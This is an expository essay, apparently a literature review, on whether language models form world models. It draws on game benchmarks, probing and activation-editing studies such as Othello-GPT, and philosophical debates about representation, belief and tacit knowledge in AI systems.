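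Chess remained difficult for language models well into 2026. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 models played more than 800 games, and none could beat a program that plays like a human amateur. In July, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reported results from another test, ChessBench. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played at the level of a novice and lost up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves. One version of Claude Opus made legal moves only 8% of the time, but 73% when given a list of them.

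The improvement with the list suggests that working out the legal moves was a large part of the difficulty. The post, whose summary Claude wrote, goes further and treats this last result as proof that the model could not keep track of the board. But a player who has the list doesn't need to know where the pieces are, and Opus still failed to give a legal move 27% of the time. Something else, such as the required answer format, must have caused those failures, and it may also have caused some of the failures without the list.

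Newer models have overcome some of the weaknesses that Marcus described. OpenAI reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. Players of this long game must keep track of places, belongings and past events. The models that do best at ARC-AGI-3 work out the rules of unfamiliar games and follow them, so new letters in noughts and crosses are unlikely to defeat them. The chess results above don't cover models released since September 2026, so they leave open whether those models still make illegal moves.

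Marcus's general claim that language models never form a proper model of anything is no longer tenable for the strongest systems. GPT-6 Astra's notes on a game persist, can be updated, and represent particular things and their positions, which is most of what his definition requires. He could reply that a model in written notes is not an internal one. We can't settle that by watching the games, because a player who consults her notes and one who remembers the board may make the same moves.

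## What has been found by looking inside the models?

Outsiders can read the notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing ARC-AGI-3 but can't examine its activations, so the findings below come from small networks that researchers trained themselves and from models whose developers published the parameters.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe makes a guess about the world from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

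score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents who has the top in stories like the one about Penny, Janet and Jack. They run the network on many such stories and record the activations after each one. They then adjust the probe's weights until stories in which Jack has the top get high scores and the others get low ones, and test the probe on new stories. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can pick out more complicated patterns.

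A successful probe shows only that the network contains the information, which may be unremarkable. The text of a story determines who has the top, so a network that merely stored the text would contain that information too. A powerful probe could then work out the answer from the stored text, which is why van Duijn and colleagues are cautious about nonlinear probes. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained network with random parameters. But even if the probe does better on the trained network, that doesn't show that the network uses the information.

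Editing the activations tests whether the network uses the information that a probe detects. Researchers change the activations until the probe's output indicates that Janet has the top, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether its next words fit the altered story. The words must fit that story rather than merely change, because a large enough edit to the activations will disrupt any output.

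### When does a readable pattern count as a world model?

The criteria that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025 build on both tools. Their basic requirement is that a simple function g, such as a linear probe, turns the activations into a simplified picture of the world:

g(activations) = φ(world).

Here φ produces a simplified picture, like a floor plan of a living room. Without a limit on g, almost any network would qualify, because a complicated enough function could compute that picture from the stored input.

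Their main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and did so as well as the best specialised systems of the time. Here the world is the reviewer and her feelings, φ keeps only whether those feelings are favourable, and g reads off that neuron's activation.

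Some such findings would be trivial, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the picture directly from the input. The sentiment neuron should meet this condition, since no single character of a review reveals what the reviewer thought. They call a world model "emergent" only if no equally simple function can read the picture from the output. If Radford's team had trained the network to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, a sentiment neuron would have been a by-product of the task.

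The picture must also affect what the network does. Radford's team found that the network wrote positive or negative reviews depending on the value at which they fixed the neuron. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, so it is at most a partial model of what the network responds to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that in general-purpose systems researchers can hope to find only "local" world models, which operate on just some kinds of text.

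### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li had earlier led the best-known study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). His team trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times.

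A reader who wants to work out a disc's colour from a list of moves has to follow every capture since the disc was placed. Nonlinear probes on the trained network identified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so it could not have worked out most of the captures by itself. Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

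The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe read one disc as having changed colour, and compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board state encoded in its activations, because it could not have memorised the right moves for positions that never occur.

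Yildirim and Paul relied on this study when they called the leap of faith realistic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls the study a compelling example of an internal model of something external.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, so a disc that stays black switches from one to the other after every move. The network predicts both players' moves, and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white.

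Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations. Pushing the activations in the "mine" direction for a square made the network predict moves as if the disc there belonged to the current player. This reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. Millière and Buckner take the edit to show that the represented board state causally determines the network's outputs.

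The linear result answers the worry that the probe did the work, because a weighted sum is too simple to follow a chain of captures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to measure how much the network contributed. He compares a probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

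Garg's floor for the mine-and-yours board is 81%, the accuracy possible from knowing who placed each disc while ignoring all captures. The probe closes 92% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below its floor of 80%, so its score was not evidence that the network tracked captures.

From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes computes the correct moves at an earlier layer than the correct board state, and it does so more often as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods work near the end, when most empty squares are likely to be legal moves. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predicted moves in endgames, so the network seems to use both the board and these simpler methods.

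### A board made of heuristics

In 2024 another group of researchers traced how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. They found a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if somebody has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule does not apply to other parts of the board. It is also unreliable, because it checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not whose discs are on them. When the rule gives the wrong answer, the network corrects those squares in later layers.

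The researchers also found hundreds of neurons that respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because some squares are rarely playable early in the game. Their best guess was that the network relies entirely on independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it had also learned a more general method.

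Many of these heuristics work out the board from the list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. Some readers took them as a refutation of the world model, but they would be a rival explanation only if they led directly from the list of moves to the next move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for more rules of this sort, still describes the network as updating its board first and then using it to predict. A clerk who used a thousand rules of thumb to keep his railway diagram up to date would still have a diagram. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria don't depend on how the network produces the picture, so the Othello board still meets them.

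The heuristics are evidence against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello. Someone who understands trapping can apply it anywhere on the board, and on a larger board too, but Othello-GPT seems to have learned it separately for many places. This may be because the network has only eight layers of calculation and so cannot replay a 60-move game one move at a time. The evidence that it models the position is much stronger than the evidence that it models the rule by which moves change the position.

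### Larger networks and simpler games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven existing language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 that are more than 200 times the size of Othello-GPT. After training on all the random games, each model's preferred move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%.

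Yuan and Søgaard then aligned the activations of pairs of models and measured their similarity. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%, and they conclude that the models had learned the layout of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but it looks weaker, because the scores compare the models with each other and not with the board. Two networks could resemble each other because they share heuristics. The models had also learned from only 20,000 games, and on random games between 27% and 38% of their top-ranked moves were illegal. The study shows that larger models can learn legal play, but the best evidence that a network uses a representation of the board still comes from the edits to Othello-GPT.

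Those edits may work so well partly because of the rules of Othello. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained identical networks on simplified versions of the game. In one, players could place a disc next to any of their own, which made captures rare. In others, discs never changed colour. Probes could read the board from every network, but each simplification made edits less effective, even the one with rare captures, where predicting the next move still requires keeping track of the whole board.

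Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network condenses the history of a game into a board only as far as accurate prediction requires. We would expect this from Yildirim and Paul's proposal. The result also shows that a probe can reveal little about how a network uses the information the probe finds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a network with one layer, but that edits to such shallow networks are much less successful than edits to deeper ones.

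### Colours, places and directions

Ordinary text is much harder to study because nobody can write down the true state of the world it describes, so researchers have mostly looked for small parts of the world with a known structure. In the 2021 colour study that Yildirim and Paul cite, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour terms in BERT, an early language model, slightly resembled a standard three-dimensional colour space.

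In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places from Meta's Llama 2 as it processed their names. The probes were accurate enough to draw recognisable maps, and other probes recovered dates. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that such a map is learned in their sense, because word statistics already contain so much geography. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces that geography to how often two place names occur together, which depends mainly on the distance between the places. It proves that simple word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, will therefore arrange the names like a map. The same reasoning explains why these models arrange the months in a circle, and may explain why language models arrange hues like a colour wheel.

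Some clues to geography have little to do with distance. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that, among common words in such fixed lists, British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to the names of eastern places, while the names of American universities and cities, such as "Purdue" and "Anaheim", were closer to those of western places. A probe could therefore estimate a place's longitude partly from whether people tend to write about it in British or American English.

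A prompt that contains a place name does not include statistics about the words that tend to appear around that name, so Llama 2 must have stored something about geography in its parameters. Garg finds that the spelling of a name alone predicts 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, and that the probes recover between 63% and 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained in the world and United States data. But the probes did no better than spelling for places in New York City, where many names contain a borough or a street number. Llama 2 therefore does encode a map of the world, but the map may be only a summary of word statistics. A probe also can't show whether Llama 2 uses the map when someone asks which of two cities is farther east.

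Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of space in a small Llama model. They gave it sentences using six spatial relations, such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence states it. More interestingly, opposite relations tended to have opposite directions in the activations, and the direction for "above and to the right" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "right".

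This neat geometry appeared mainly after Tehenan and colleagues had reduced the activations to a few dimensions. In the full activations of the deepest layer they tested, "left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off, so they were almost unrelated. The combined directions were on average 67 degrees from the expected sum, compared with six degrees after the reduction. They report that adding these directions to the activations steered the model's output. But they counted an edit as successful if the output contained the matching words, and an edit could achieve that by making the word "above" more likely. The Othello edits had to pass a stricter test, because changing one disc had to alter which moves were possible on other squares.

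### Keeping track of boxes

Andreas described how a language model might keep a record of who has what in a story and update it with each sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this idea on three models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

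If the model had updated a full record, probes should have found the location of every object in its activations at the end of the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of each object mentioned in the prompt were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that tested only whether an object was in Box 1 were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model processed the changes in order, layer by layer. They conclude that it gathers the relevant facts all at once when it reaches the question.

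The model therefore searches back through the prompt when asked about a box, rather than updating a record of the contents as it reads. That is a reasonable method for a system that can attend to its whole prompt, but its handling of removals is less sound. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model attaches a tag to the jar, which makes the model less likely to name the jar as the contents of any box. If somebody later put a jar into Box 4, the tag might suppress the correct answer. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of mistake from this mechanism, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. Simply asking the models what the boxes contained had not revealed these weaknesses.

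Tang and colleagues' result doesn't show that language models are incapable of following changes step by step. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that models trained specifically to follow objects through a series of rearrangements consistently learned one of two mechanisms for doing so. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models had less reason to follow changes step by step because the prompts name each object and box explicitly. They also had the models answer immediately, whereas current systems can write out intermediate steps.

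A model may also represent only part of the state. In a 2024 NeurIPS study, Zichao Li, Yanshuai Cao and Jackie Cheung had language models move objects between containers to reach a goal. Further training on the task strengthened the models' tendency to represent what they needed to reach the goal rather than the full state of the containers and how actions would change it.

### A map that is present but unused

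*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model has a map but makes little use of it. The researchers assigned a fruit to each position on a hidden grid and gave the model a list of the fruits passed on a random walk. If "lime" followed "fig", the two were neighbours. After a few examples of moving two steps to the right, the model had to make the same move from another fruit.

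The models did poorly at first, even though a linear probe could read from their activations which fruits were neighbours. They did better when the prompt began with complete examples from other grids of the same shape, with the fruits in different places. The probe read the grid no more accurately than before, but removing the information about the grid from the activations now hurt performance more than it had without the examples, relative to removing a random part of the same size. The examples apparently led the models to use information about the grid that they already had.

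This makes wrong answers harder to interpret. Matsutani and colleagues adopt Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which requires that the representation contribute to the predictions. Under this definition, the same model can have more of a world model with one prompt than with another.

### From states to causes

Nearly everything researchers have found this way represents a present state, such as the position of discs on a board, the location of a city or the contents of a box. In Andreas's terms, these representations are maps.

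Some evidence concerns dynamics, meaning how one state leads to the next. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents which discs the latest move has captured. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fed the network games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and could identify whether a move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. Cao and colleagues have not yet edited the activations to test whether the network uses this information. A network that represents the board and its legal moves could also detect a violation without any general representation of the rules.

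The clearest evidence of looking ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned to play chess extremely well but is not a language model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that its activations represent the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on these representations.

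A network can also predict motion without an abstract representation of what is moving. Brodjian and colleagues trained one on a simple world in which two discs drift across a flat area and an observer receives a single row of pixels at a time. Probes could recover the discs' positions, but edits based on those probes did not move the discs in the network's predictions. The network seems to predict the next image by shifting its recent images along and refining the result.

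Evidence of causal structure inside large language models is rarer still. The word "causal" in these studies can mislead because it usually describes a representation's effect on the network's output. The edits to Othello-GPT show that the represented board causes the predicted moves, but not that the network represents anything as the cause of anything else. Studdiford and Lupyan's edits come somewhat closer to showing this. They identified parts of language models that respond to the relations that matter in everyday causal problems, though those parts are not a causal model.

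A more direct test would use cases like the lamp at Dale, which lights up before each train arrives. Researchers could find where a language model represents the lamp and the train, and edit each representation in turn. If the model represents the train as the cause, editing in a train should also light the represented lamp. Editing the lamp to be lit should add a train in a prompt where somebody saw the lamp come on, but not in one where a technician switched it on by hand.

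## When does an internal structure count as the model's own knowledge?

A language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Suppose researchers find a pattern in its activations that links each country to its capital, and that editing the pattern changes the model's answers. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the model knows that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Representationalists hold that a system has beliefs or knowledge only if it has inner representations of the right kind. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs or knowledge if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

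A representationalist has to show that the pattern is a representation, that it represents cities and not just their names, and that it guides the model as a belief would.

### When a pattern represents something

According to Yetman, meeting four conditions is enough for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, and the system can use that information. Using it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change slightly, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

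"Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where R is the internal state, z is the feature of the world and H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability that Conant and Ashby used. In the story about the top, suppose that Janet and Jack are equally likely to have it, so the uncertainty is one bit. If a network's activations indicate the right owner nine times out of ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information.

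Any amount of information above zero meets this condition, so the other three have to rule out a lot. A printed map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but nothing a driver does with the map depends on that information, so the map doesn't represent ink for her. Researchers can check the conditions in a language model with probes and activation edits. Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT's board state meets all four.

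The condition about behaviour is the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide which changes in circumstances count. BERT, the early language model from the colour study, tended to classify a second sentence as following from a first if it used only words from the first. It would therefore classify "The lawyer thanked the judge" as following from "The judge thanked the lawyer". This shortcut worked on common test sets but failed on one that researchers had designed to expose it. In Yetman's view, whether BERT's behaviour was robust depends on whether we want to explain its scores on the common tests or find out how well it understands language. Representationalists therefore face the same choice as Paul, who has to decide which wordings of a question a reliable system must answer correctly.

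### Cities or city names?

Even a state that meets all four conditions might represent only text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines this possibility using the theory that inner structures represent what they mirror. Mirroring alone can't be enough, because it is too common. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. More careful versions of the theory say that a structure represents what it mirrors only if the system uses the match to succeed at its tasks.

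Activations in a language model that mirror the relation between countries and capitals may also mirror how often the names occur together in text, and the model may be using only the second match. This possibility, rather than coincidence, is the main worry. Williams therefore asks whether the model's later calculations respond to the relation between the internal states, and whether the model succeeds because that relation matches the world.

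There is some evidence that the calculations do respond. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some language models get from a country to its capital by adding a particular vector to their activations. The researchers took the vector from a question about Poland and added it while the model was processing other countries. It pushed the model towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so the vector is only part of the mechanism.

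To show why success is harder to assess, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. The model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

Williams proposes to identify a model's task from its training, much as some philosophers identify the purpose of a behaviour from why it survived. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, but the habit survived because those things were usually flies, so these philosophers say the snapping is for catching flies. Next-token training rewards probable text whether or not it is true. But when people rate a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, the truth of an answer can affect its rating and, through the rating, the model's parameters. Williams concludes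 that models trained this way can have the task of getting facts right.

But training on ratings favours the answers that raters believe. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". The case is stronger for models that developers train to repair software, because whether a program runs or crashes doesn't depend on what anyone believes. By Williams's reasoning, those models' tasks concern real software as well as text about software.

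A model trained only on next tokens could also represent real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write. Williams suggests testing this by adjusting a model's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of names that occur together most often, which probably differ for Australia. Whichever adjustment improves the model's performance more would indicate which pattern it uses. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that resembles half of this test. They changed two language models' activations for a city so that the location read by a probe was further from the true one, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. They didn't make the corresponding adjustment for word statistics, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were using geography.

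### What would make a representation a belief?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. The internal states must carry information, affect the output, support recognisable reasoning, mirror what they represent and result from a process of selection, which for these models is training.

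The condition about reasoning is the most demanding. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that Othello may be a poor test of it, since the rules of a game are more like a grammar than a physical process. They rely partly on a study by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. In this small, artificial case, networks recovered something about the process behind their data, as Yildirim and Paul hoped compression might allow. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, represented a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it.

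On nearly every theory of belief, a representation counts as a belief only if it guides action together with desires. For example, a captain who believes there are rocks ahead steers away from them because she also wants to keep her ship afloat.

Believing a claim also means taking it to be true. A person can represent the claim that Kraków is the capital of Poland without believing it. Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes could find a marker of truth in an early Llama model. Their probes distinguished true statements from false ones with 72% to 97% accuracy, but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, with some falling below chance. The probes were apparently detecting a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original examples. The model might still have a marker of truth that they missed.

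Language models that work as agents provide better evidence of action. When a coding agent changes its plan after a failed test, it is natural to say that it wants the tests to pass and believes the fault is in a particular file. Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for caution: the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour comes from a mixture of training and instructions that may not add up to a single set of goals.

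The first reason is weak, because an employee who adopts her employer's goal still has that goal. The second no longer applies when the software saves notes for later sessions. The third is more serious, because if small changes in wording produce conflicting behaviour, there may be no stable belief or desire to attribute. For example, no single belief about how well round things support other things explains both GPT-4's answer about the ball and its answer about the sphere.

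Goldstein and Levinstein discuss two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. Neither reply works well for GPT-4's answers about balancing. On the first, GPT-4 would have a different belief for each wording of the question, which explains very little. On the second, it is unclear why a wrong answer about a cube would please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires.

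### Beliefs that explain behaviour

An interpretationist doesn't need to find a belief inside the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a good explanation of behaviour should make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to apply. Saying that a woman bought coffee because she wanted some meets this standard, because it also predicts that she will stop after a few cups and may come back tomorrow. The claim that an apple fell because it wanted to doesn't meet it, because we can tell when the apple has this desire only by watching it fall.

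The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this rival view as well as they can against the objection that language models can write new sentences. A program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another at random might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. The program got the words and the grammar from people who meant something by them. Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of what language models write can get its meaning in a similar way.

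New names are harder to explain on Gopnik's view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the training data uses it for him.

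A defender of the library view must say which people gave the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers, its developers, the user and the reader, and find a problem with each. For example, if the user's intentions were essential, the name would refer to nobody when a random program happened to produce the same prompt. They think it would still refer to Robespierre. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 intended to refer to him. For an interpretationist, the simplicity of this explanation is evidence that GPT-4 has beliefs, desires and intentions.

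The argument depends on the judgement about the random prompt, which a sceptic can reject. An intermediate explanation is that GPT-4 represented Robespierre and linked the new name to that representation while it wrote. This would account for the text without attributing any desires to GPT-4. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that some philosophers would prefer such an explanation.

Lederman and Mahowald assume only that interpretationism might be true. Someone who thinks it is 30% likely to be true, and is sure that GPT-4 has beliefs if it is, should think it at least 30% likely that GPT-4 has beliefs.

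Paul objects that interpretationism is too coarse. The railway clerk with a diagram and the clerk with a list of journeys give the same directions, so an interpretationist who looked only at those directions would credit both with the same beliefs about the line. Interpretationists can reply that they also consider what each clerk would do in other circumstances, such as after a new station opened. This distinguishes the two clerks, but it couldn't distinguish the clerk with the diagram from one whose list covered every possible change to the line. Because Paul wants to separate kinds of knowledge, the way a system reaches its answers matters too.

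### A cause shared by many answers

In practice, the two views rely on much of the same evidence. Researchers infer what a pattern of activations represents from the inputs that produce it and from how the output changes when they edit the pattern. The edits to Othello-GPT's activations, for example, are evidence that the model represents the board only because the moves it then predicted fitted the altered board. Research on a network's internals therefore depends on behavioural evidence, although the edits produce behaviour that no prompt could.

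In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. This kind of knowledge depends on how behaviour is produced but may require less than belief does. For example, people have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule if it shapes their speech even though they can't state it.

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned all hundred sentences separately, and another has learned the twenty words. Both understand every sentence. But if the second speaker forgets what one name means, she stops understanding the ten sentences that contain it, because her understanding of all ten depended on the same inner state. Davies calls this shared dependence causal systematicity.

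Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding replies that certain features of language models' architecture satisfy Davies's requirements, which include conditions on semantic description and syntactic structure. The vector that takes a language model from a country to its capital looks like a good candidate for tacit knowledge, because one operation helps produce the right answer for Poland, China and Somalia, whereas a list of separate facts would contain no such operation.

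This proposal distinguishes the clerk with the diagram from the clerk with the list, even if they would always behave alike. It also makes the testable prediction that damaging the shared mechanism should make the model do worse on all the questions that depend on it and on few others. But tacit knowledge need not be about causes. A single mechanism could produce all of a model's answers about capitals, or about which months are rainy, without representing what causes anything.

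### Modest attribution and the view that models are tools

In everyday speech, people already say that chatbots know and believe things. Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, consider two common arguments that such talk is always mistaken. One is that a model's apparent abilities break down in new cases, and the other is that its behaviour has a different causal explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues think that both arguments count against attributing a full human-like mind to language models, but that neither rules out all mental states.

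They defend the modest position that our ordinary practice of describing language models in mental terms gives us some reason to accept those descriptions, unless there is evidence against them. They limit this to mental states that don't require much of the system that has them, and they count knowledge, beliefs and desires among these. They recommend more caution about consciousness.

But ordinary practice is a weak guide. People also credited the horse Clever Hans with arithmetic and Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA with understanding. The modest position is most plausible where researchers have ruled out the obvious shortcuts. The position also helps less with worldly knowledge, which requires more than instrumental knowledge does.

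A rival view comes from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere, who argued that a scientific model represents some part of the world only because scientists use it to do so for some purpose. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a machine in which coloured water flowed between tanks to show how money moves through an economy. The water in a tank stands for savings only because economists read it that way. If language models are like this machine, the knowledge belongs to their users, as Goddu and colleagues say of all tools.

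But some things represent without a user to interpret them. A rat's place cells help it find its way even though nobody reads them. Williams's account also suggests an important difference between the machine and a language model. Phillips decided what each tank would stand for and could relabel it, but nobody decides what most of a language model's activations stand for. Training changes the parameters according to how well the model performs, and researchers then have to discover what the activations represent, which they may get wrong.

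### Using a map and making one

Even when a model clearly has a representation and uses it, people may overestimate the model's abilities. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that a system has a meaningful map and reasons with it, then asks what other abilities this implies.

Suppose six places may be joined by passages. Each of the 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs of places either has a passage or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible maps. Two systems have the same correct map and the same procedure for searching it. Both can determine whether a passage joins two places, whether one place can be reached from another, and which route is shortest. They can also find routes the mapmaker never thought of.

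Both systems then receive reports about a second environment, whose six places have the same names as those in the first. The reports state, for each of the fifteen pairs of places, whether a passage joins the two. One system draws a new map from the reports and answers questions about the new environment correctly. The other keeps using its old map. Asking more questions about the first environment could not have revealed this difference, because both systems would have given the same answers.

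Wu makes a similar point about rules. A system might correctly apply any stated rule, such as "a device belongs in the category if it has a trigger and a charge", but be unable to work out the rule from labelled devices, even if only one possible rule fits them.

Wu distinguishes five kinds of capacity, and says for each what the evidence leaves unproved:

| What researchers have established | What they may attribute | What they have not yet shown |
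|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something in different forms, and this affects its output | Recognising the thing in forms of those kinds | Learning new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| It applies a rule or structure by a method known to work | Classifying and drawing inferences wherever the method works, including in untested cases | Discovering the rule or structure |
| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning and applying what someone describes | Learning the same things from examples |
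| It repeatedly learns from observations that settle the answer | Learning from such observations | Choosing which observations to make |
| It keeps and reuses what it has learned after an interruption | Remembering under those conditions | Remembering for longer or in other conditions |

The rows don't rank systems by intelligence, because a system could keep a map for years without being able to make one, or make an excellent map and lose it when the session ended.

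Wu places Othello-GPT in the second row because it applies its representation of the board to new games of Othello. It acquired that representation during training, so its success doesn't show that it could learn the rules of a different game from examples after training. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to choose their own experiments, so the best models' success there is evidence that they can both choose observations and learn from them.

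It may also be unclear which system to credit. When a language model works with files and programs, these may supply a map, store one the model has made or do part of the reasoning needed to make it. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own notes during the games, so its files didn't supply the map. But when it ran a simulation it had written, the computer did some of the work, so the model and its tools should be credited together for the result.

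Wu's examples prove only that a system can use one representation without being able to acquire another. They don't show that any particular language model lacks either ability, and Wu accepts that other evidence about a model could justify attributing both. Knowing something also doesn't usually require being able to discover it.

### World models and understanding

People sometimes say that a system with a world model understands its subject. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a model has an internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. At the second level, a model represents the state of the world, as Othello-GPT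 represents the state of the board.

At the highest level, a model grasps a principle that connects many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a small network that learned addition with numbers that wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there, which also gave the right answers for pairs it hadn't trained on.

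Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallized" because the network applies a principle fixed in training. Understanding is "fluid" if a system can find a new principle while working on a problem. The adding network belongs in the second row of Wu's table, while fluid understanding requires the ability to learn from observations.

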